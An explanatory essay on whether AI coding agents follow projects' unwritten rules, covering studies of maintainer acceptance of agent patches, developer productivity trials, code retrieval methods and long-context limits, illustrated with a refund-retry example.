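Yu and colleagues offer two checks on their judges. At least two of the three models agreed in 95% of cases, but this is a low bar. With three possible verdicts, three judges who picked at random would produce a majority 78% of the time. The more useful check is a comparison with two human experts on 318 patches, where the models' verdicts matched the human ones 80.8% of the time. (The researchers also report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.79, which is hard to reconcile with 80.8% and three possible verdicts.)

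So about one verdict in five was wrong, or at least debatable. Errors in both directions might roughly cancel out in the overall violation rate, but they matter more for small differences, such as the five or six points gained from guidance or the gaps between models. Random errors would also make any real association between passing tests and following rules look weaker.

A more serious problem is how the constraints were chosen. Some come from the review of the change that fixed the bug, so the reviewer wrote them after seeing a person's first draft. The agent starts from the code as it was before that review and cannot read the comments. DesignHunter counts a suggestion as adopted only if the first draft went against it, so the human contributors must have broken many of these rules too, and they then got a chance to revise their work. SWE-SHIELD therefore shows fairly convincingly that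 agents' first attempts need a review, but not that they need one more than people's first attempts do. Yu and colleagues also found that some human patches accepted by the projects do not fully meet the constraints.

### What maintainers would accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) includes the human comparison that SWE-SHIELD lacks. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models and decided whether they would merge each one, or accept it into the shared code. All but 31 of these patches had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches came from people.

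The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other, or change their minds over the years, so METR treats 68% as the best score one could expect. A model whose patches they would merge on 34% of problems therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. With this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. Overall, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

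The maintainers could reject a patch for not properly fixing the problem, for breaking other code, or for poor code quality. Only the quality category clearly covers project rules, and it includes both departures from the project's standards and code that is just too long-winded. Some of the other rejected patches had ordinary bugs that the tests missed. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality, while GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

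METR does not regard this as a fundamental limit on agents. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the task easier for the agents. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also saw signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was small and statistically insignificant when METR looked only at the leading model of each period.

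OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests can also reject solutions that work, because the tests in a pull request exist to check one particular change. METR looked for this in a small sample and found it in only one of 27 problems.

### FrontierCode and the newest models

More recent scores come from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on the projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also defined what makes a change acceptable in their own project, so nobody has to reconstruct those standards from old discussions.

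Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, with larger changes and more projects. FrontierCode's instructions are less complete than the long, precise specifications in most coding benchmarks, so the agent has to work out the rest from the code. It should reuse what the project already has, follow its conventions and write tests that would catch real bugs. Some criteria check thoroughness. For example, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a parallel part, and a careful agent would fix both.

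Each task has a weighted list of criteria, and a solution that fails any blocking criterion gets zero. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes the previous version, a model's score is an average over five attempts at each task.

At the launch of version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Grok 4.7 came next with 28.6%, and Kimi K3 scored 17.7%, the lowest of the eight models that Cognition compared across versions. The eight models had been much closer together on version 1.1, between 43.9% and 54.6%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison.

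Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of solutions that a maintainer would merge. Because no attempt can score more than 100%, the model must have cleared every blocking criterion in at least 49% of its attempts, and probably in more. An attempt that scored zero may not have broken a project rule, because the blocking criteria also cover whether the code works.

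The standard may also be higher than the one these projects apply day to day. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because Cognition's checks often found subtle flaws in that change. In one case, an agent auditing the tasks found a security hole in the project's own code.

In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which relies on tests, and 29.3% on the first FrontierCode. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and 13.4%. The two benchmarks have different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure rule-breaking alone, but it does show that a high score on one kind of benchmark is a poor guide to the score on the other.

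### When the developer already knows the rules

All these studies judge code that an agent wrote alone. In most companies, a developer works with the agent and can supply the missing rules, so missing knowledge should make the work take longer.

METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects had about 1.1 million lines of code each. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

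The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to shorten them by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One is what they call implicit repository context. Developers reported that the AI did not use important tacit knowledge about their projects. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code, and reviewing and cleaning up took 9% of their time. They also lost more time on the tasks they knew best. This would make sense if the AI lacked knowledge that the developers had, but people are also faster at familiar work and have less to gain from help.

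The researchers call this part of their analysis speculative, and they did not measure how much of the 19% came from missing knowledge. The developers' complaint could also cover both knowledge that nobody had written down and knowledge in the repository that a better search would have found.

In August 2025, METR began a follow-up study to test whether newer tools had changed the result. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026). The returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero.

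METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the true gain is probably larger. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but cannot say by how much. The newer tools may have picked up more project knowledge, or they may only have improved in other ways.

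### The same agents in different projects

If unwritten rules matter a lot, an agent's success should depend heavily on the project it works in. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compared 10,623 pull requests by agents with 36,102 by people in the same 280 public repositories. The main outcome was the time until a person or an automatic system merged or closed the pull request.

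Repositories differed more in how they dealt with agents than in how they dealt with people. The variance between repositories in waiting time was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). Where waits last several hours, an agent's pull request typically takes about 2.8 times as long in a slow repository (one standard deviation slower than average) as in an average one, and a person's takes about 2.2 times as long. The variance in how often repositories rejected pull requests was 2.39 times as large for agents as for people.

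This is compatible with the idea that agents do well where a project follows common practice and badly where it has its own rules. But Russo measured waiting times and rejections, not code quality. Most repositories received pull requests from only one type of agent, so some of the variation may come from the choice of agent. The repositories also varied more in the size of agents' pull requests than in the size of people's. An author sets the size before review begins, so part of the difference may arise before a project applies any rules to the change.

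Instruction files did not explain the variation. Just over half of the repositories had one, but accounting for this hardly changed the result. Russo recorded whether a file existed, but not what it contained. The data also end in July 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

### Whose knowledge is in AI-written code?

Companies have handed over much of their programming to agents. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. Epoch AI analysed the repository of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and found that on a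 small but growing share of working days, a single contributor merged changes that three AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

These figures rule out the possibility that agents break important rules so often that correcting them takes longer than writing the code by hand. If they did, a company with thousands of changes to make probably wouldn't leave nine-tenths of its code to them. Anthropic's engineers can apparently supply whatever project knowledge the agents lack with an acceptable amount of effort.

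But the share of code an agent writes doesn't show where the knowledge behind the code came from. Suppose an engineer at the online shop tells the agent to make refunds more reliable, never to retry them, and to leave the staff's list alone. The agent then writes the whole change using only the project rules that the engineer supplied.

Anthropic's 90% figure also leaves out the code that engineers throw away, since it is the share of kept code that came from an agent. Goedecke's estimate that a developer keeps only about 10% of the agents' output is compatible with that figure, because a team could discard nine out of ten attempts and still have an agent write nearly all of the code it keeps.

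A 45-fold rise in code can bring a smaller rise in useful work. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can produce longer code that does the same thing, or split one job into several pull requests. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. More violations of project rules would produce this pattern, but so would giving the same number of reviewers much more code to check.

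It would be more informative to know how often engineers correct an agent for breaking a rule it could have found in the repository, and how often they have to explain a rule that was not there. Acceptance is weaker evidence, because a change may have been merged without real review. In Russo's wider sample of public repositories, 57.7% of the agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes.

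## Can an agent find the scattered pieces it needs?

In the refund example, the settings value and the documentation page were both in the repository, but the agent opened neither. An agent may break a rule it has read, but it can follow an unread rule only by luck or by guessing it from the code. Large repositories don't fit into the context window, so the agent or its harness has to select which text to include, a step engineers call retrieval.

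### Three ways to search

Suppose someone asks the shop's agent to "make refunds more reliable when the payment company is slow". The decisive fact is on a documentation page that uses the payment company's own vocabulary and states that "idempotency keys have no effect on reversals". A reversal is a refund, and an idempotency key is an identifier that lets the payment company recognise a repeated request. The page shares no important word with the request to the agent.

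Command-line agents such as Claude Code and Codex mostly search by keyword. They usually use grep, which prints every line containing a string that the model chooses. Here the model would probably start with "refund", which would match the refund function, its tests and perhaps the line in the settings file, among many others. The agent would open the refund function, see the name of the code that contacts the payment company, and then search for that name, so each search supplies words for the next. It would reach the documentation page only if it searched for "idempotency" or "reversal". A model that has learned about payment systems could choose those words, but it would need a reason to look into why refunds have no retries.

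Keyword search needs no preparation and always covers the current files. An older form, BM25, works without an agent. It ranks files by how often they contain the words in the request, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for file length.

Embedding search tries to compare meanings. It needs an index, which a program builds in advance by cutting every file into chunks and passing each chunk through an encoder. An encoder is a neural network that turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The encoder also turns the request into a vector *q*, and the program compares *q* with the vector *d* of each chunk by computing the cosine of the angle between them:

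cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ) / (√(*q*₁² + … + *q*ₙ²) × √(*d*₁² + … + *d*ₙ²))

A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles and count as unrelated. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, a request at (2, 1) would score 1 against a chunk at (4, 2), 0.8 against (1, 2) and 0 against (−1, 2). The chunks with the highest scores go into the context window. "Reversal" and "refund" turn up in similar texts, so the documentation page has a fair chance of a high score, but so do the shop's returns policy and every other page about refunds.

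*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) describes two further weaknesses. Cutting files into chunks can separate a class from its methods, and searching by approximate similarity is poorly suited to following an exact name from one file to another.

Code also has a structure that ordinary text lacks. A parser can record which function calls which, and the harness can give the model this record as a short map of the repository or as a graph to follow. The graph links the refund function to the code that contacts the payment company, then to all the other functions that use that code, and then to the shared retry code. An agent that followed these links would see that the other functions all retry and the refund function doesn't. But the graph only records function calls, so it doesn't lead to the page about reversals in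 the documentation folder or to the old commit message.

In *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes logical queries over such records, for example to list every function with more than 15 parameters. At the shop, a query for functions that contact the payment company without using the shared retry code would return exactly one result, but someone would have to think of writing that query.

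The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) also covers a method that runs the program and flags the code a failing test executes as possibly faulty. The method requires a test that triggers the problem, and nobody at the shop has written one for the double refund.

### Requests that share no words with the code

Ordinary bug reports have the same problem as the refund request. Xu and colleagues give the example of a "login failure" whose cause is in code named `AuthManager` or `ValidateToken`. Benchmarks partly hide this difficulty. More than half of the problem reports in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, name the file, class or function that needs fixing. Existing search systems performed much worse when Xu and colleagues tested them on queries without such names. But these queries described the structure of the code, such as its number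 of parameters or branches, which people rarely do in bug reports.

By contrast, *SHERLOC* (2026) found that capable agents edited the right files about as often when researchers hid the file and repository names in SWE-bench Verified's problem reports. But the reports still described the faulty behaviour, and the projects are famous enough for models to remember their layout.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity with a codebase helps. In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the files a fix would change without seeing the repository. The models did much better on Ansible, a widely used automation tool, than on two other projects, where they often guessed the wrong folders. They would have no such advantage with a company's private code.

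*BLAgent* (2026) examines 14 cases in which a retrieval system left the right file out of its first 15 suggestions. In seven, the report's wording pointed to a different part of the program. In five, the system found the file where the symptom appeared, but the fault was in code that file relied on. The other two were feature requests. One was about Django's template tags, but the change belonged in the general configuration code. A graph of the code's dependencies might have helped with the five cases where the fault was in other code. For the seven with misleading wording, the agent would have needed to understand how the program behaves, or to keep looking after the obvious file turned out to be wrong.

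### How much of the necessary code do agents open?

*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) consists of 1,136 repair tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. Experts marked the code needed for each repair by hand, starting from the patch that the project had accepted and tracing the functions, classes and data it depended on. GPT-5 then received only the marked code and made several attempts at the repair. If any attempt passed the tests, a second expert removed any code that seemed unnecessary. If none did, two more experts marked the code independently, and all three agreed on a final version. The average task needs about 460 lines of code in four files.

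The researchers recorded what agents opened on a subset of 500 tasks. Recall is the share of the necessary code that an agent opened, and precision is the share of the opened code that was necessary.

| Harness, all with GPT-5 | Search method | File recall | File precision | Line precision | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Basic shell commands | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 47.2% |
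| Agentless | Embedding search | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | Special search and viewing commands | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Special search and viewing commands | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | Graph of the repository | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 51.2% |

The elaborate harnesses gained little over the simple one. The best file recall among them was five points higher but came with many more irrelevant files. Prometheus's solve rate was four points higher, which could be chance. Changing the model made a bigger difference. In the simple harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 53.0% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 36.4%.

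An agent has to read a function to know that it is irrelevant, so low line precision is not a fault in itself. But it does fill the context window with text that the task doesn't need.

Agents also lost some of the necessary code after opening it. Before submitting a patch, each agent had to declare which code it considered essential, and the researchers compared the code it had inspected with what it finally used. They measured a loss of 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 0.43 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Devstral 2. An incomplete declaration doesn't prove that a model ignored the code, but the two models with the largest losses also solved the fewest tasks.

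These figures probably overstate how well agents find project rules. The experts only had to mark enough code for a patch that passes the tests, and the shop's agent passed every test without the page about reversals. An expert marking the refund task this way could have left that page out.

### What should the agent read next?

Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, use a broader definition. They count a file as relevant if reading it would help with the next step of the work, whether or not it resembles the request. From the public history of 25 repositories they built 345 samples in four tasks:

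- Given a description of a change, find the tests that belong to it (106 samples).
- Given a reviewer's comment on one file, find the other files needed to deal with it (80).
- Given the output of a failing test, find the source file that causes the failure (101).
- Given one edit, find the other files it affects (58).

In logs from the first three tasks, GPT-5.4-mini opened none of the needed files in 35% of samples, compared with 27% for GPT-5.4 and 29% for GPT-5.5. A file counted as needed only if the project's history provided evidence for it, so an agent got no credit for finding a different file that was just as useful.

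The agents may have stopped searching too early. GPT-5.4-mini read about three files per sample, and the other two accessed about six. In a small follow-up with 45 samples, GPT-5.5 found a needed file in 51% of cases when it started with no files. When Qin and Xie first gave it randomly chosen *irrelevant* files, it made more than twice as many tool calls and found a needed file in 73% of cases. Starting with files chosen by a retrieval method raised this to between 76% and 80%. Each condition ran only once per sample, so the small differences mean little. But the irrelevant files contained nothing useful, so the improvement from 51% to 73% suggests that the agent had been giving up too soon.

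The best retrieval method depended on the task. Embedding models did best at finding tests and the context of a review comment, while a repository map did best on failing tests. For failing tests, the map put 84% of the needed files in its top 20, compared with 50% for the embedding model Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B had the best overall score for ranking a needed file early. A failure message usually includes the test's name, so an embedding model tends to return test files, whereas a map can lead from the test to the code it exercises. But when an authentication test failed in the web server Caddy, one embedding model ranked the right file first and the map left it out of its top 20.

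Agents and indexes also often failed on different samples. In 17% of samples, the larger embedding model, Qwen3-8B, had a needed file in its top 20 but GPT-5.4 never opened one. The reverse happened in 10%, and both failed in roughly another 10%.

Sometimes the repository doesn't contain the solution, and a search should return nothing. Qin and Xie collected 50 real problem reports that maintainers had traced to another project, an outside service or a user's mistake. They let three retrieval methods return nothing when the best match scored below a threshold. One keyword method rejected all 32 reports that they had paired with the wrong repository, but only about a third of the 50 real ones. With thresholds set on realistic cases, all three methods did worse than if they had always returned something, because they also rejected many requests that the repository could answer. A high score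 shows only that a text resembles the request, so a page about refunds can match a request about refunds even if the reason for the rule is in a contract. This test used only the scores, so an agent that reads the results might still notice that something is missing.

Agent Retrieval Bench does not measure whether better retrieval leads to better patches. In the follow-up experiment, for example, the agent could search and read but could not edit or test code.

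### Finding all the files

In Fattha and colleagues' count, only 14% of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified change more than one existing file, compared with 86% in SWE-bench Pro. With several files to find, a respectable success rate for each one becomes a poor rate for the whole set. If an agent finds each of four needed files with probability 0.7, independently of the others, it finds all four with probability

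0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24.

Such an agent would miss at least one file in about three-quarters of tasks. To find all four files in 90% of tasks, it would need to find each one about 97% of the time.

Independence is only an approximation, because files refer to each other and finding one often leads to the next. In the extreme case where the agent finds either all four or none, its chance of finding all four is 70%. Some files may also be harder to find than others. If the agent has a 0.9 probability of finding each of three files but only 0.1 for the fourth, the average is still 0.7, but the chance of finding all four falls to 7%. The refund task looks more like this case, since the code is easy to find and the page about reversals is not.

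Searching again can help a lot. If the attempts are independent, a second one cuts the chance of missing a given file from 0.3 to 0.09, which raises the chance of finding all four to 69%. A third raises it to 90%. But repeating a search for "refund" returns the same files, so the agent benefits only if it searches for something new, usually a name or an idea from what it has already read.

Fattha and colleagues gave agents using newer models 105 problems from Ansible, the library catalogue Open Library and the web browser qutebrowser, and asked which files a fix would change. Codex with GPT-6.1-Terra listed every required source file for 50 of the problems. It did so for 29 (35%) of the 83 problems that involved at least two such files. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model in a simple harness, did about equally well, with 51 of the 105 and 32 of the 83. GPT-6.1-Terra, the stronger model, listed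 fewer wrong files and used about an eighth as many tokens. The standard is strict, because the actual fix may include a few changes that weren't essential.

Most of Haiku's success came from exploring over many turns. Fattha and colleagues used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision. Haiku scored 0.20 when it saw only the problem report, and 0.68 when it could explore the repository with short programs it wrote itself. Purpose-built search tools added 0.02, which wasn't statistically significant. Dividing the repository among specialist agents, with a map of who covered what, didn't help either. Four published search systems, which gave the same model less freedom to explore, reached 0.59 at best.

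Documentation was harder to find than code. On the older Ansible problems, GPT-6.1-Terra found 73% of the code files that needed changing but only 23% of the documentation files. Most of those documentation files were prose guides that the problem reports didn't mention. On qutebrowser it found 91% of the documentation files, but nearly all of these were the same reference page, which a program generates from a settings file. The shop's page about reversals is much more like the Ansible guides. The comparison is indirect, because GPT-6.1-Terra was looking for pages to update and the shop's agent needed a page to read.

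### Does a prebuilt index beat an agent with grep?

An agent that can search repeatedly has an advantage over a single lookup in an index. *CodeGrep* (2026) describes an agent trained specifically for keyword search that produced high-quality results for 43% of tasks, compared with 7% each for BM25 and an embedding index. A fairer comparison lets an agent query the index any number of times.

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared two agents on 720 questions about 15 Python projects. One agent searched an embedding index itself. The other, a planner, sent a sub-agent to search with grep and similar commands and received only a summary. The agent with the index answered 65.2% of the questions correctly and the planner 46.2%, and each correct answer cost less than half as much with the index. But one of the four models, Gemini 3 Flash, accounts for much of the difference in accuracy. Its gap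 was 50 points, while the others had gaps of 6 to 11. Also, 41.8% of the planner's failures arose at the hand-off between planner and sub-agent, which has little to do with grep, so the experiment is stronger evidence against careless delegation than against keyword search.

An index helps weak models most. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested models with fewer than two billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Before any special training, one of them found 26% of the needed files in SWE-bench Lite with grep and 57% with embedding search, where it didn't have to guess the names used in each project. After training with each tool, it found 71% with grep and 73% with embedding search, and grep was clearly better for identifying the exact function to change.

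The best evidence for a strong model comes from *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without an index that combined keywords, embeddings and a graph of function calls, keeping everything else the same. Across 91 tasks with three runs each, the agent solved 50.4% with the index and 41.9% without it, a statistically significant difference. OpenCode, a separate agent built around keyword search, solved 45.3% with the same model, not significantly different from the result with the index. Bhola and colleagues work for the company that makes the harness with the index, and that harness may rely on its index more than a harness designed for grep would. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) found grep generally more accurate than embedding search, but for searching old conversations rather than code.

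An index can also improve the search far more than it improves the result. In Bhola and colleagues' experiment, agents with the index had at least one needed file among the first five they turned to in 85% of runs, compared with 44% without it. The share of solved tasks rose by only about eight percentage points. Presumably, some agents without an index found the right file later, and some with an index found it early but still wrote a faulty patch.

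## If the whole codebase fits in the context window, can the model use it?

The leading models now accept up to a million tokens at once, so for a small project a harness could skip retrieval and load every file. The shop's agent would then have the refund function, the settings value and the page about reversals in its window from the start, but it might still fail to use them.

### What fits, and what it costs

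If a line of code takes about ten tokens, a rough figure that varies with the language, a million-token window holds about 100,000 lines, minus the space taken by the model's output. Naur's factory-monitoring system, at 200,000 lines, would need two windows. The projects in METR's 2025 trial, at about 1.1 million lines each, would each need eleven.

Company codebases can be far bigger. According to the website claudekit, the payments company Stripe reported that Claude Fable 5 performed a 50-million-line Ruby migration in one day instead of an estimated two months. At ten tokens a line, that is 500 million tokens, or 500 full windows, so the code cannot all have fit in the context window at once. A larger window also wouldn't give the model access to all of an organisation's code. Jarmak says large organisations spread their code over many repositories with access restrictions, and no single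 account can reach all of them.

Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens at its release in June 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, so filling its million-token window once costs $10. Every request includes the whole prompt, so 50 requests would cost $500 for input alone. Storing the repeated text lowers the cost. In its cost calculations, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 counts stored text at 1.25 times the input price the first time and a tenth of the input price on each reuse. The first request would then cost $12.50 and the other 49 would cost $1 each, for a total of $61.50.

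Most of that money would go to irrelevant text. The average repair in CONTEXTBENCH needed about 460 lines of code, or roughly 4,600 tokens, which is less than half a percent of a full window.

### Why extra text can get in the way

Language models combine information from different parts of a text through a calculation known as attention. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, it compares that token's query with the key of each token it can see. A close match gives a high score *s*. The model then turns all the scores into weights that add up to 1:

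weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₖ))

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718… raised to the power *x*. Finally, the model multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. A token with a weight of 0.5 supplies half of this mixture, and one with a weight of 0.0001 supplies almost nothing.

Suppose that one token is relevant and *n* others are distractors with equal scores. If the relevant token scores *m* higher than each distractor, its weight is

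exp(*m*) / (exp(*m*) + *n*).

This equals one half when exp(*m*) = *n*, so the required margin is *m* = ln *n*. For 10,000 distractors the margin is about 9.2, and for a million it is about 13.8. If the margin stays at 9.2 while the number of distractors grows from 10,000 to a million, the relevant token's weight falls from 50% to about 1%.

The required margin grows slowly, though. A hundred times more text raises it by only 4.6, and training may well produce margins that large. Similar text is a worse problem than the amount of text. If ten distractors score as high as the relevant token, that token gets at most one eleventh of the weight, even if the rest of the text is short. The shop's other pages about refunds are such distractors.

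This calculation leaves out a lot. A real model repeats it in many layers, with several sets of queries and keys in each, so one set can pick up what another misses. Scores also depend on position, and a fact usually spans several tokens. A small weight may be enough if the distractors' values roughly cancel out. Some models compute attention over only part of the text. A model that reasons in writing can also copy an important line into its output and work from the copy. The calculation gives one reason why a longer context can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose.

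### Finding, combining and aggregating

The simplest use of a long text is to find one stated fact. If someone asks whether the payment company recognises repeated refund requests, a single page contains the answer.

Combining several facts is harder. To work out what would happen if the shop retried its refunds, a model needs that page, the shared retry code, and the fact that a payment can succeed even if no response arrives.

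Aggregation requires the model to check the whole codebase, for example to list every function that contacts the payment company without retrying. If the model misses one function, its answer is wrong, and it can't confirm from any single passage that the list is complete.

Early tests mostly measured whether models could find information in a long text. The "needle in a haystack" tests of 2023 hid a small piece of information in the text and required the model to retrieve it. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker et al., 2026) recounts two results from 2024. Models did worse when the important information was in the middle of the text, which became known as "lost in the middle". The RULER benchmark found that the effective context length of most models, meaning the length at which they still performed well, was rarely more than half of the advertised window. By 2025, researchers were calling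 the general decline in quality as the input grows "context rot".

Those results come from models that are now several generations old. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) notes that many of the older tests are now too easy to separate good models from bad ones.

### Scores at a million tokens

GraphWalks, a benchmark from OpenAI, fills the window with links between items that have meaningless names. In the "parents" task, the model must list every item that links directly to a given one. In the other task, a breadth-first search, it must follow the links outwards and list the items a certain number of steps away. The first task is aggregation by exact match, while the second also requires the model to combine links into chains. Anthropic's *System Card* reports these F1 scores, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

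| Task | Length in tokens | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 256,000 | 99.96 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents | 1 million | 97.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Breadth-first search | 256,000 | 91.1 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Breadth-first search | 1 million | 79.4 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, made almost no mistakes on the parents task at 256,000 tokens. In four of five runs it missed one item in one problem, and in the fifth it missed none. At a million tokens it lost only 2.5 points, while GPT-5.5 lost more than 30. When the task required following chains, even Mythos 5 lost almost 12 points.

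The companies' scores are not exactly comparable. OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's scores, while Anthropic clarified the instructions and corrected a scoring flaw for its own models. Customers cannot repeat the million-token test through Anthropic's public service because the problems slightly exceed its limit. Both companies have released stronger models since June, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

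Anthropic also says that Fable 5 stays focused across "millions of tokens" in long tasks. One context window can't hold that many, so these tasks must involve summaries, notes or separate calls. The claim is therefore not about reading a single text of that length.

GraphWalks resembles the record of which function calls which in a program. But a coding agent could trace those calls with a short script instead of reading the code. Reading the whole text matters more for questions a script can't answer, such as whether two pages describe the same restriction in different words.

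### What makes a text hard, apart from its length

Jain and Velingker kept the input length fixed and varied other aspects of the task. They gave models a list of about 26,000 random words (roughly 128,000 tokens) and asked for the only five consecutive words in alphabetical order. In a second version, they planted eight near misses, which were runs of five words with one neighbouring pair out of order. Each model attempted each version 100 times at high reasoning effort.

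| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the sorted run | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest sorted run, without being told its length | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find the sorted run, with near misses scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Find the sorted run, with the same near misses grouped around it | 98% | 70% | 64% |

Scattering eight near misses through the list reduced a nearly perfect score to almost zero, and grouping them together restored the score. Jain and Velingker suspect that the group forms a distinctive region that the models can find and then examine closely. If so, the grouped version is easier partly because the near misses show the models where to look.

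The number of items to check also mattered. GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10% when the words were shorter, so that 60,000 of them took up the same 128,000 tokens.

The scores in the table also depend partly on how much checking the output limit allowed. GPT-5.4 scored 62% when it could write at most 16,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and 92% on the same task when it could write 128,000. Reaching the limit was the most common cause of failure. A higher limit also improved GPT-5.4's results on the harder versions, but they stayed below its score on the simple one.

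Near misses did much less damage in real documents. With scattered near misses, Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49%, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%. But codebases are a lot like the artificial lists, because programmers copy functions, change a detail, and put the copies in different folders. The shop's functions that contact the payment company all look alike, and the one that matters differs by a few missing lines.

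Qin and colleagues looked for similar effects in 6,550 questions about real texts, which they took from 17 existing datasets. The texts were between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens long. The researchers measured how much of each text was evidence for the answer (scope), how widely that evidence was scattered (dispersion), and how many steps of reasoning depended on one another (depth). If *L* is the length of the text, *S* the total length of the evidence, and *H* the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last, then

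scope = *S* / *L*

dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*).

Suppose the shop's codebase has a million tokens. The settings entry is 50 tokens long, the page about reversals is 450, and the stretch of text from one to the other is 600,000. The scope is 500 / 1,000,000, or 0.05%, and the dispersion is about 0.6. If the harness put the page next to the settings entry, the dispersion would drop to zero, even with the same text in the window. Looking up the two facts counts as one step of depth, because neither lookup depends on the other. Concluding that a retry could pay a customer twice is the second step, and rejecting the shared retry code is the third.

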